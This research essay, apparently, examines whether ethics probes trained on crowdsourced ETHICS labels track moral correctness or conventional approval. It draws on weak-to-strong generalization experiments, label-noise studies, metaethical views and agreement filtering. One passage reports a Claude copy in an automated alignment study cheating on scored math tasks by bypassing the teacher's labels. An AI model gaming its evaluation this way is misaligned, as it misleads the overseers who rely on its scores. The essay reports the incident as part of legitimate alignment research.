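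EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, repeated the experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. On three of the ETHICS parts, teacher, student and ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999, which left no gap between teacher and ceiling for the student to close. Xu and colleagues' probes classified only 84% to 95% of ETHICS items correctly in a far larger model, so the small teacher's near-perfect scores probably come from a shortcut in how the items were prepared.

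Burns and colleagues explain the improvement over the teacher by what the large model has learned before. It may already represent the task well, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. To encourage this, the researchers trained it partly on its own predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × (error against the teacher's label) + α × (error against the model's own rounded prediction)

With α raised to 0.75 for the largest models, median recovery with the weakest teacher rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works when the model's confident answers are better than its teacher's. If the model is confident about what people approve of, the method would only make it more confident about what they approve of.

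Long training also hurt accuracy, which often rose at first and then fell as the large model learned its teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment, judged by the correct answers, raised recovery on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Nobody could pick that moment for an ethics probe without known correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, naming the teacher's quality and excessive training as the main limits.

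Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this result, because language models have had little training in imitating small models. They have been trained extensively to predict what people write, so the errors of human annotators should be easier to copy.

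Most of these results come from fine-tuning, which changes the whole model, whereas training an ethics probe leaves the model unchanged. Burns and colleagues saw similar trends with linear probes. In EleutherAI's replication, probes trained on the weak labels did poorly on many datasets, though they occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. Fine-tuning on flawed labels did make the correct answers easier for a probe to read. Probes trained on correct answers averaged 72% on the original large model and 78% on the fine-tuned one, but this gain depended on having correct answers to train the probe.

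Methods have improved since. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working for five more days, recovered 97% on the same chat data. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. However, it gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training.

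The copies of Claude could improve their methods because a server with the correct answers scored every attempt. One copy cheated on the mathematics tasks by ignoring the teacher and telling the strong model to choose the most common answer, which was usually right. In ethics, choosing the most common answer means following conventional approval, and no server could identify the cases where that fails.

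### Random errors and learnable ones

Burns's team also used probes on science questions to separate random errors from systematic ones. The teacher was a linear probe that was given only some of the numbers in each activation. The student was a probe that was given all of them, so it could learn to copy the teacher exactly. The student largely copied the teacher and was hardly more accurate.

The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the teacher's accuracy. The student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels were.

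A third version most resembles a crowdsourced dataset, in which annotators make some mistakes independently and share others. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher given 300 numbers. The student trained on them was about as accurate as the teacher's original labels, so training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

In an extreme test, every prompt included a sentence giving the teacher's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" A fine-tuned model could copy the teacher by reading that sentence. On average it recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Training it partly on its own predictions raised the average recovery to only 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. A model that can predict annotators' verdicts well from the scenario alone may not need such a hint to copy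 them.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found the same difference in models learning addition. The models still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the training answers. In data of similar accuracy, a model's own wrong answers did more harm than random ones because its mistakes had a pattern.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half its probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, just under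 half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

The preference for truth under random errors is modest, and smaller models didn't have it. Not every false rule removed the preference. When a rule made only the first multiplication in each solution wrong, the correct version still had a 55.6% share. In models of up to three billion parameters, the result depended on whether a model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. When it could, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to about 43%.

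These models began with no knowledge of arithmetic, whereas an ethics probe reads a model that has already learned a great deal. The result therefore applies more to the training of that model than to the training of the probe. If the text a model learns from consistently makes the same moral mistake, there is little reason to expect the model to correct it.

Even an unsystematic-looking set of errors can do harm if it falls in the wrong places. *SIMIT* (2026), which describes a way for models that handle images and text to improve themselves, measures this with

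δ = P(label wrong | model wrong) − P(label wrong | model right)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model would get 100 of the items wrong without training. If the label errors are spread evenly, five fall among those 100 items and 45 among the other 900. The label error rate is then 5% in both groups, so δ, the difference between the two rates, is 0. If 40 of the errors fall among the 100, the rates are 40% and about 1%, and δ is 0.39. The labels are equally accurate overall in both cases, but in the second they reinforce the model's mistakes. Annotators and language models learn from much the same culture, so δ could well be high for moral labels.

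Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data in which a cue usually points to the right label but misleads in a minority of examples. They proved that, given enough labels, the student outperforms its teacher if this minority is equally common in the data the teacher learned from and the data it labels. The advantage shrinks with the square of the difference between the two proportions. Annotators who rarely meet cases like the clerk's dismissal in ordinary life might therefore be especially poor teachers on a dataset full of them. The researchers suggest retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, which again helps only if the student tends to be right when it is confident.

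### From easy cases to misleading ones

Another approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to label only easy examples, where annotators seldom err, and hope that a probe trained on them also works on hard ones. The short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS suit this approach well because workers wrote them to be clear.

Training only on easy examples often works in part. When Burns's team trained models only on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, training on easier examples generally lowered accuracy even though every label was correct, but large models often still did well.

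Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

Divergent moral items are more like questions where a wrong answer seems obviously right than like difficult chess puzzles. A difficult puzzle takes longer to solve, and a player may know that they haven't solved it, but an annotator in 1935 could have judged the clerk's dismissal acceptable in a second, without any doubt.

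Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models pick up what is true or what sounds true from examples in a prompt. The examples were plainly true or plainly false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, so what sounded true and what was true coincided, as approval and correctness do in most moral datasets. The models were then tested on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year.

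Across saved versions from training, the model switched between tracking what was true and what merely sounded true, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Related tests show that such changes can be abrupt. In one, the answers to the example sums happened to count upwards, so the model could either do the next sum or continue the count. OLMo3-32B, an open model, was right 81% of the time at one point in training, 0% slightly later, and 81.7% soon after.

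Larger models were steadier, but they showed the same jumps on harder tasks. The models learned from examples in the prompt, so probes may behave differently. Still, someone who found that an ethics probe tracked correctness in one version of a model would have to check the next version too.

### A few good labels or many cheap ones?

If some correct labels are available, they can make up for many poor ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared ways of spending a fixed budget on labels. A correct label cost an imaginary dollar, and a label from a small model cost ten cents. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the small model's labels first and then on the correct ones. The best results, averaged over three tasks, were as follows.

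| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Cheap labels help at first because they are right more often than not, but they stop helping once the model has learned what it can from them. After that, money is better spent on correct labels. At a budget of about $257, a mixture works best, with many cheap labels for learning the task and a few correct ones for improving further.

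Larger models need fewer good labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions after training on ten correctly labelled examples, though this may partly reflect its earlier training. Adding two labelled examples to each prompt improved accuracy by up to five percentage points for the same money, and it mattered little whether those two labels were correct.

This means an ethics probe could work well if trained on a large crowdsourced dataset, then on a small set of better verdicts. But the better verdicts would have to be right where the crowd is wrong. Labels made carefully by people who share the crowd's errors would cost more but repeat those errors.

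### When something else is more prominent than truth

Even when no labels are wrong, a method can pick out the wrong feature because that feature is more prominent in the model. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed this for methods that look for knowledge in activations without using labels. In its experiments, these methods found whichever feature was most prominent. One leading method searches for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and the paper proved that features unrelated to knowledge can also meet this condition.

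In the quirky models, a probe of this kind recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, because the additional data gave it more chances to learn something other than truth.

Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods followed political leaning rather than correctness on LIAR, a dataset of fact-checked statements. Probes trained with correct labels on an easier task did the same. None of the methods learned from systematically wrong labels, and political leaning is uncorrelated with correctness in LIAR, so the failures come from the prominence of political leaning. The only methods that avoided this failure combined many directions found by principal component analysis.

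A second dataset, Civil Comments, consists of reader comments from a news site. With a prompt about whether a comment was toxic, the methods mostly identified toxicity. With a prompt about whether it was sexually explicit, all but one matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was a prompting method that labels examples in repeated rounds, using each round's labels to guide the next. Combining many directions, which had worked on LIAR, failed here.

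The effect of a rival feature depends on how prominent it is. In the arithmetic problems, extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five percentage points and a change of tense by less than two. Both did less harm than a character's support for one of the solutions. Approval is probably more like the character's opinion than like punctuation, because it reflects what people think is right.

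The researchers also mixed arithmetic solutions with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They wanted the methods to score the solutions confidently and give the political claims middling scores, because they considered such claims to have no objectively correct answer. The test shows how confident a method's scores can be when no fact supports them, though it leaves open whether moral claims also lack a correct answer.

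*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variation in a method's scores comes from differences among the arithmetic solutions rather than among the political claims. A method that treats both kinds of claim alike gets 50%, and one that gives every political claim a middling score gets close to 100%. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some were good at the arithmetic. One method marked every liberal answer as correct. A confident score from a moral probe is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a moral fact.

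The team had hoped that combining methods would help, because easy labelled examples could rule out irrelevant features and a label-free search on the real task could find features that the easy examples missed. The combinations sometimes did better than the individual methods, but none did so reliably on all the tests.

### What carries over to moral labels

With enough examples, annotators' independent mistakes are probably a minor problem for an ethics probe. Their shared errors are more serious, because models and probes in the experiments usually reproduced errors that followed a learnable pattern. The main exceptions, such as the false rule about multiplication, don't yet have a good explanation.

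The moral case may be easier in one respect than these experiments, most of which used labels that were wrong far more than 5% of the time and so pushed probes strongly towards the wrong answer. If crowd labels are rarely wrong, a probe could still learn correctness, as long as the model represents correctness prominently. But on LIAR, political leaning beat truth even though no wrong labels favoured it, and approval may be just as prominent in a language model.

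Researchers could measure how these two influences combine. They could take a factual dataset with a prominent rival feature, such as LIAR, and make a small share of the labels follow political leaning instead of truth. Raising that share from zero would show how many such labels it takes for a linear probe to track political leaning instead of truth. Repeating the test with less prominent rival features would show how much that threshold changes. To apply the result to ethics, researchers would still need to know how prominent moral correctness is in the model compared with approval.

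## Does the answer depend on what moral correctness is?

The error calculation assumed that approval and moral correctness differ on 5% of items. Nobody has measured that share, and its true size depends partly on what moral correctness is. If a group's own standards make acts right or wrong, a perfect predictor of the group's approval would make few errors about moral correctness. But if right and wrong don't depend on what anyone thinks, whole populations can be mistaken about many acts. Philosophers have defended both views and positions between them.

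The choice of view hardly matters for etiquette because, as Dale and Saad point out, people's attitudes determine what counts as good manners. The views differ on acts such as cruelty and unjust dismissal.

### Relativism

In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) compares moral judgments with judgments of height. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall apart from any comparison. Harman thinks that, similarly, an act is wrong only in relation to some set of moral demands.

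The argument that people can be subject to different demands has two premises. First, a demand applies to a person only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because they are ignorant of the facts, have not thought something through, or have a defect such as irrationality. Second, two people can accept different demands at the most basic level without either having any such failing. In Harman's example, middle-class Americans typically accept a demand not to cause animals needless suffering, while the Hopi, as the philosopher Richard Brandt described them, did not accept so strong a demand. If neither group has such a failing, the demand applies to the Americans and not to the Hopi.

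Suppose American annotators label tormenting a bird as wrong. A probe that fits their labels perfectly would be right about people who share their morality, but not about people who reasonably reject the demand not to torment birds. Harman considers it a misuse of language to judge people by a morality they don't accept. A relativist therefore needs to know what the person in a scenario accepts, which crowdsourced datasets rarely record. Once someone has chosen a group, though, a probe should find something close to that group's approval.

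Even under this relativism, a group's judgments can differ from what the probe should find. If a group tolerates hurting animals only because it falsely believes they feel nothing, the demand not to hurt them still applies to its members, and labels that record their tolerance are wrong. Harman distinguishes this relativism from the cruder view that an act is wrong whenever a person or group thinks so, which he finds implausible.

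Harman suspects that some professional criminals reject the ban on killing without being ignorant or confused. If so, the argument implies that the ban doesn't apply to them, which is hard to accept. Harman defends the first premise by arguing that a moral demand gives people a compelling reason to act, and that people have such a reason only if they could decide to act that way through sound reasoning of their own. William Frankena had replied that a reason can justify an act without being able to motivate anyone. Harman calls this reply ad hoc but admits that he can't prove the premise. Anyone who is more confident that the ban applies to these criminals than that the premise is true has good grounds for rejecting the premise.

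### Approval under better conditions

Ideal observer theorists also connect moral correctness with approval, but they say an act is right if an imaginary, ideal observer would approve of it. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, the observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine everyone's experience. On this view, the observer's approval makes the act right, so there is no further moral fact for the observer to detect.

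Other philosophers define value or rightness by what ordinary people would value or desire under better conditions. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), David Lewis holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, but denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium in which Lewis's paper first appeared, also contains a stricter theory by Michael Smith. For Smith, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to principles of reason. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable, at least other things being equal.

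Smith contrasts morality with love of a city. People in Leningrad loved their city because they had grown up there, and they fought for it. They had no grounds for thinking that a Berliner was mistaken to love Berlin. People who fight for justice, however, think that it deserves their devotion and that someone who cares nothing for it is mistaken. An annotator who sincerely labels an act "wrong" is therefore doing more than reporting a dislike, and the label can be incorrect even when it perfectly matches the annotator's reaction.

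On these views, approval labels are biased evidence of moral correctness, and researchers can partly describe the bias. Annotators know little about each case, spend little time on it and may favour people like themselves. Researchers could improve those conditions and see how the labels change. Suppose that 90% of annotators in 1935 accepted a clerk's dismissal when it was described in one line, 70% after reading her work record, and 45% after also hearing from her. The trend would be better evidence than the first figure of what ideal judges would think. But the annotators might have changed their answers out of embarrassment, so someone would have to decide which changes counted as improvements.

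*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) argues that people can often predict an ideal observer's reactions without being ideal themselves, just as zoologists can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. People can also ask others to point out their hidden biases, or consult admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who set up a house for the homeless during the Great Depression. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can know anything about ideal observers. It helps less with errors that a whole society shares, because a society tends to see the people it already approves of as admirable.

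A language model could plausibly learn something about improved approval, because its training text contains many accounts of people who changed their minds after learning more. But no one who wrote that text was omniscient, so the model would have to extrapolate.

There may also be no single answer to extrapolate towards. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) discusses what such theorists should say if people's responses don't converge. If fully informed, impartial people would still disagree about animals, Lewis's "we" has to refer to some particular group, and we again face the relativist's question of whose standards to use. On Smith's theory, if no suitable principles of reason are valid, every judgment that an act is right is false, unless we change what we mean by "right".

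### Naturalist realism and Moral Twin Earth

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, treats moral facts as largely independent of people's opinions, like scientific facts. People used the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry, and many of their beliefs about water were false. Their word still referred to H2O, because H2O was what they drank, washed in and slowly learned about. Boyd thinks moral words refer to natural properties in a similar way.

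Horgan and Timmons (1996) set out the account in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. Roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. The property then "regulates" the use of the term. They combine this with David Brink's proposal that moral properties concern what helps or hinders human survival, needs and capacities.

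Suppose damage to human needs regulates how people use the word "wrong". Most labels would then follow that property, and the rest would be mistakes. Boyd's view gives more reason than most views to hope for a probe that avoids those mistakes, because it implies that the property has helped shape the text language models learn from.

However, people learn the word "wrong" largely by hearing what others condemn. If local disapproval regulates their use of the word better than damage to human needs does, then on Boyd's account of reference "wrong" would refer to the property of being disapproved of locally. Boyd rejects the idea that moral principles mostly reflect convention, and expects ordinary moral reasoning to correct people's beliefs over time. Whether it does is partly a historical question, so a dataset collected over a few months can't settle it.

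Horgan and Timmons object that Boyd's account leads to relativism after all. Their argument, known as Moral Twin Earth, adapts a thought experiment about water. On Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ. If they say "Water isn't H2O", they aren't disagreeing with us.

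People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" to praise, blame and decide what to do, just as we do, but a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose overall well-being regulates our use and a set of strict duties regulates theirs. We call a lie that saves a life right, and they call it wrong. On Boyd's account, the words refer to different properties, so both statements could be true. Yet the two sides seem to disagree about whether to tell the lie. Horgan and Timmons call a relativist account "chauvinistic" if it explains away real disagreements by tying reference too closely to one group's usage.

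The same problem could arise for two probes. If a separate language model were trained on each planet's text, and a probe fitted to the local labels, each probe might find exactly the property that regulates its planet's moral words. If the planets really disagree, at least one probe has found a mistaken standard, and neither its accuracy nor any analysis of local usage would reveal this. The same could happen with one probe trained on labels from the annotators of 1935 and another trained on labels from today's annotators.

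*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends Boyd by stressing the condition about knowledge in his account of reference. For "wrong" to refer to a property, the property must cause people to use the word, and their beliefs about it must also tend towards the truth. Two communities that now use the word differently might therefore refer to the same property, provided both are slowly learning about it. But Horgan and Timmons could describe a case in which each community keeps learning about a different property, and the communities would still seem to disagree.

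We don't defer to scientists about what is good the way we defer to chemists about what water is. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) offers another response. It suggests that the properties that regulate our moral beliefs are the morally significant ones rather than those that best explain events, and that we need moral theory to identify them. If this is right, researchers could discover exactly which features of an act lead annotators to call it wrong and still have to work out which of those features make it wrong.

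### Non-natural facts, or none

G. E. Moore argued that goodness isn't a natural property. A competent speaker can't seriously wonder whether a bachelor is an unmarried man but, as *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains, can always ask whether pleasantness is goodness. Moore concluded that pleasantness and goodness differ, and thought the same would hold for any natural property. Boyd's comparison with water is a reply to this argument, since people could once sensibly wonder whether water was H2O. Regan (2003), in *How to Be a Moorean*, defends Moore's position but acknowledges that many philosophers find non-natural properties incredible.

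David Enoch's term "robust realism" covers a similar view, which *value realism and idiosyncrasy* describes as the view that people discover value that is already out in the world. On this view, the gap between approval and moral correctness could be very wide. A practice could be wrong even if everyone approved of it and kept approving after learning every natural fact about it.

It is also unclear how training text would carry information about such facts. Water affects what people write about water, but a non-natural property presumably has no physical effects. Most realists accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some ordinary respect, so a complete description of an act settles whether it is wrong. A model could represent everything in the description and still lack the rule that connects those facts to wrongness. The moral opinions and arguments in the text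 are a good guide to that rule only if people have some way of knowing moral facts.

Error theorists, following John Mackie, think that people who call an act wrong are trying to state a moral fact, and that what they say is false because there are no moral facts. On this view, a perfect approval probe would miss no moral facts. The best classifier for ETHICS would answer "not wrong" to everything, though it would match only about half the labels. Anyone who accepts error theory but still wants an ethics probe would have to choose another target, such as what people would want on reflection.

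### Evolutionary debunking

Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge the idea that people can know independent moral facts. Dale and Saad illustrate them with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that evolution affected our values in much the same way.

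Sharon Street turned this into a dilemma for realists in 2006. Natural selection favoured people who cared for their children and returned favours, because they left more descendants. A realist could say that selection had no connection with moral truth. But there are vastly many possible sets of values, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed people towards the true ones. A realist could instead say that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis, because caring for children leaves more descendants whether or not it is right.

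If the argument works, replacing one group of annotators with another won't help a realist, because they all belong to the same species. Humans also wrote the arguments and dissenting opinions in a model's training text.

Enoch has defended a version of the main realist reply, known as a third-factor explanation. Suppose survival is generally good. Selection made people value things that promote survival, so their values would tend to match the moral truth even though neither caused the other. Survival is the third factor because it explains both why people hold these values and why the values are roughly right.

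Debunkers object that the third-factor reply assumes survival is good, when they are questioning whether we know any moral truths. Realists can answer that people also can't show that their eyesight is reliable without relying on some of what they see. Some critics also object that debunking arguments would undermine many non-moral beliefs. I think the third-factor reply is enough to resist the conclusion that evolution makes all moral knowledge hopeless. It offers much less support for evolved preferences for one's own group, because survival being good doesn't imply that outsiders matter less. A realist therefore has more reason to distrust labels on the treatment of foreigners or animals than labels on assault.

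Street's own solution is constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on people's attitudes and the outcome of some procedure applied to those attitudes. On this view, if people had evolved differently, the moral facts would have been different too. Dale and Saad reply that this doesn't protect every moral belief. Suppose that the procedure is reflection with full information, and that someone who believes wasting food is always wrong would give up that belief after learning how it evolved. Evidence about how the belief evolved is then evidence that it is false, even though people's attitudes determine the moral facts.

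Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter for AI systems aligned with human values, even if they are unsound. People may want their values to change in response to good evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. A system that served their preferences would then have to consider debunking arguments. A fixed probe trained on people's current verdicts would keep rewarding their old values after those values changed.

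Allowing a system to revise its values is also risky. Dale and Saad imagine a system that correctly learns to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal feelings. The system might then reject concern for friends and family on the same grounds. If training includes no such debunking arguments, a system may change its values when it first encounters the arguments after deployment. Removing the relevant information wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the premises are scattered through large datasets and a capable system could work out the arguments itself. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, which gives several moral views influence over what the system does.

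### The clerk's dismissal on each view

The views differ on what would have made the married clerk's dismissal in 1935 wrong. They also differ on what a probe could have missed even if it perfectly fit that year's labels.

| View | When was the dismissal wrong? | What could the probe have missed? |
|---|---|---|
| Harman's relativism | If the employer accepted a demand against it, or failed to accept one only through ignorance, poor reasoning or a similar defect | Other groups' standards, and the annotators' mistakes about the facts |
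| Ideal observer and dispositional theories | If suitably informed and impartial judges would have condemned it | What people would have thought under better conditions |
| Naturalist realism | If it had the property that "wrong" refers to, perhaps damage to human needs | Cases where people misjudged whether an act had that property |
| Non-natural realism | If it was wrong whatever anyone thought or would have thought | Any moral fact that the annotators got wrong |
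| Error theory | Never, because nothing is wrong | No moral fact |

Relativists could reach either verdict. If the employer dismissed married women only because he falsely believed they did worse work, the dismissal may have been wrong by his own standards. If he would still have dismissed them after learning all the facts and thinking it through, Harman's relativist can't say it was wrong of him. For naturalist realists, the clerk's loss of her income and independence is evidence that the dismissal was wrong, whatever her employer believed.

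On all these views except error theory, there are moral facts that the probe could get wrong. Error theory doesn't support the labels either, since it implies that every "wrong" label is false. Even on the crude relativism that Harman finds implausible, where a society's accepted principles settle what is wrong there, the labels could be mistaken. The annotators could misapply the principles or misjudge what other people accept, and a small group of online workers may not represent their society. Anyone who treats one population's labels as the moral truth needs to argue that the population's standards are right and that the labels reflect them accurately.

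## Does keeping only examples with high agreement change what is learned?

Dataset builders usually deal with doubtful labels by collecting several judgments of each example and discarding examples on which people disagree. This removes most random errors but keeps most shared ones, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with one another. A probe trained on the filtered labels can therefore be even more likely to learn conventional approval.

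### The thresholds in ETHICS

The number of people who judged each item, and the level of agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues required, differed between parts of the dataset.

| Part of ETHICS | Who judged each item | When the item stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, deontology and short commonsense | Five workers | At least four agreed |
| Virtue | Three workers | All three agreed that the trait fits or doesn't |
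| Utilitarianism | Seven workers | A majority agreed with the ranking |
| Long commonsense | Reddit voters, with at least 100 votes | At least 95% of votes gave the same verdict |

How strict an agreement threshold is depends on the number of workers as well as the percentage who must agree. If the public is evenly divided over a scenario, at least four of five workers will still agree 37.5% of the time, and three of three will agree 25% of the time. The scenario then enters the dataset as a clear case, with a label that depends on which workers happened to judge it.

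If people are evenly divided on a question, 100 independent votes will almost never reach 95% agreement by chance. But Reddit users can read each other's comments before they vote, so a persuasive early comment may produce some of the agreement.

### What a four-of-five rule does to errors

To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose 95% of items are ordinary and each annotator independently gets an ordinary item wrong 20% of the time. The other 5% are like the clerk's dismissal in 1935, and each annotator gets these wrong 90% of the time.

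A single annotator's label is then wrong 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 23.5% of the time. The shared-error items account for 4.5 of those 23.5 points, or 19% of the errors.

Now suppose five annotators judge each item. On an ordinary item, the chance that at least four of them are right is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737

Requiring at least four annotators to agree keeps about 74% of ordinary items, nearly all with the right label, since at least four annotators are wrong on only 0.7% of them. The same rule keeps 92% of shared-error items, almost all with the wrong label, since at least four annotators are right on less than 0.1% of them.

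For a set of 10,000 items, different rules give these results:

| Rule | Items kept | Wrong labels | Wrong labels from shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 10,000 | 2,350 (23.5%) | 450 (19% of wrong labels) |
| Majority of five, keeping everything | 10,000 | 1,046 (10.5%) | 496 (47%) |
| At least four of five | 7,527 | 523 (6.9%) | 459 (88%) |
| All five | 3,411 | 298 (8.7%) | 295 (99%) |

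Most of the improvement in the labels comes from taking a vote. Dropping items with close votes helps a little more, but requiring unanimity makes the labels worse. It discards 67% of the ordinary items but only 41% of the items where annotators share an error, so shared errors make up a larger part of what is left.

The four-of-five rule also makes approval fit the labels much better than correctness does. With one annotator per item, a probe that followed approval perfectly would disagree with 19.5% of the labels, and one that followed correctness perfectly would disagree with 23.5%. After filtering, these figures fall to 0.9% and 6.9%, so the correctness probe disagrees with about eight times as many labels as the approval probe. Filtering removes most of the noise that Wentworth hoped might hide the labelling process.

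These results assume that annotators agree more on shared errors than on correct verdicts. Suppose instead that annotators get ordinary items wrong 10% of the time and shared-error items wrong 70% of the time. The rule then keeps 92% of the ordinary items but only 56% of the shared-error items, whose share of the data falls from 5% to about 3%. Shared error still accounts for 98% of the remaining wrong labels, but there are far fewer of them.

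An agreement filter is best at removing moral mistakes that many people already recognise. If a third of annotators in 1935 had objected to dismissing married women from their jobs, a rule requiring four of five to agree would have dropped many of those cases. With hardly any objections, the rule would have kept nearly all of them and marked them as clear.

### What goes missing with the contested cases

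Filtering also removes examples that could show which moral concept a probe should learn, such as harm or rule-breaking. Kicking a dog causes pain and breaks a rule, while returning a lost wallet does neither, so these examples can't distinguish the two concepts. A lie that comforts a dying relative can, because it breaks a rule but spares someone pain. People disagree about such lies, partly because they weigh honesty and kindness differently, so filtering tends to remove them.

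Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers, one for harm and one for rule-breaking. Clear wrongs are at (1, 1), clear good deeds are at (−1, −1), and the comforting lie is at (−1, 1). With a threshold of zero, any direction with two positive weights sorts the clear cases perfectly. The weights (2, 1) give the lie a score of −1, or "not wrong", while the weights (1, 2) give it +1, or "wrong". Adding thousands more clear cases at the same two points would not help choose between these two sets of weights.

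How much of this information a filter removes depends on its threshold. Suppose there are 100 cases like the lie, and in each one 60% of people side with kindness and 40% with the rule. If the majority of five annotators sets each label, about 68 labels will favour kindness and 32 the rule, so a probe for harm will make 36 fewer errors than a probe for rule-breaking. Keeping only cases where at least four of the five agree leaves about 34 labels for kindness and nine for the rule, which reduces the difference to 25 errors. The 95% threshold for Reddit posts would remove all 100 cases, and both probes would fit the remaining labels equally well.

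Without the contested cases, whether a probe learns to detect harm or rule-breaking depends on which is more prominent in the model. Keeping those cases would not necessarily teach the probe what is right, since the majority can be wrong about them.

Some of the disagreement that filters remove is also more systematic than the 20% random error in the calculation. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral concerns such as care and loyalty. A language model trained to predict individual labels without knowing who gave them had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses) of 62.6 out of 100. Adding separate weights for each annotator raised the score to 72.8.

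Part of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between annotators, because knowing who is judging would not help to predict purely random slips. These labels record which moral concern a tweet expresses and whether it expresses it as a virtue or a vice, so they are only indirect evidence about verdicts. If annotators' verdicts differ as consistently as these labels do, keeping only examples with high agreement removes minority opinions along with mistakes.

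### Agreement for different reasons

People can also agree on a verdict without having the same reason for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three new annotators judge each of 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part, and gave several language models the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items.

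For three of the five parts, the annotators and models also chose the reasons for their verdicts from a list. In one deontology item, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft.

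The annotators and the models often differed in this way. On the deontology items, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the three models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. On the commonsense items, the models cited respect more often than the annotators did, and cited truthfulness and promises less often.

The annotators often chose different principles from one another. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. On commonsense items, the average overlap was 0.42 between annotators and 0.35 between annotators and models. On deontology items, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the models.

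That weakens the contrast between people and models, but it matters for the labels. These items had already passed the ETHICS filters, and people still gave different reasons for their verdicts. A probe trained on the verdicts could learn any of those reasons. The study can't show which one a model uses, since the reasons a model states may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. The study also had only five annotators, with broadly similar Central European backgrounds.

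### The case for training on clear cases

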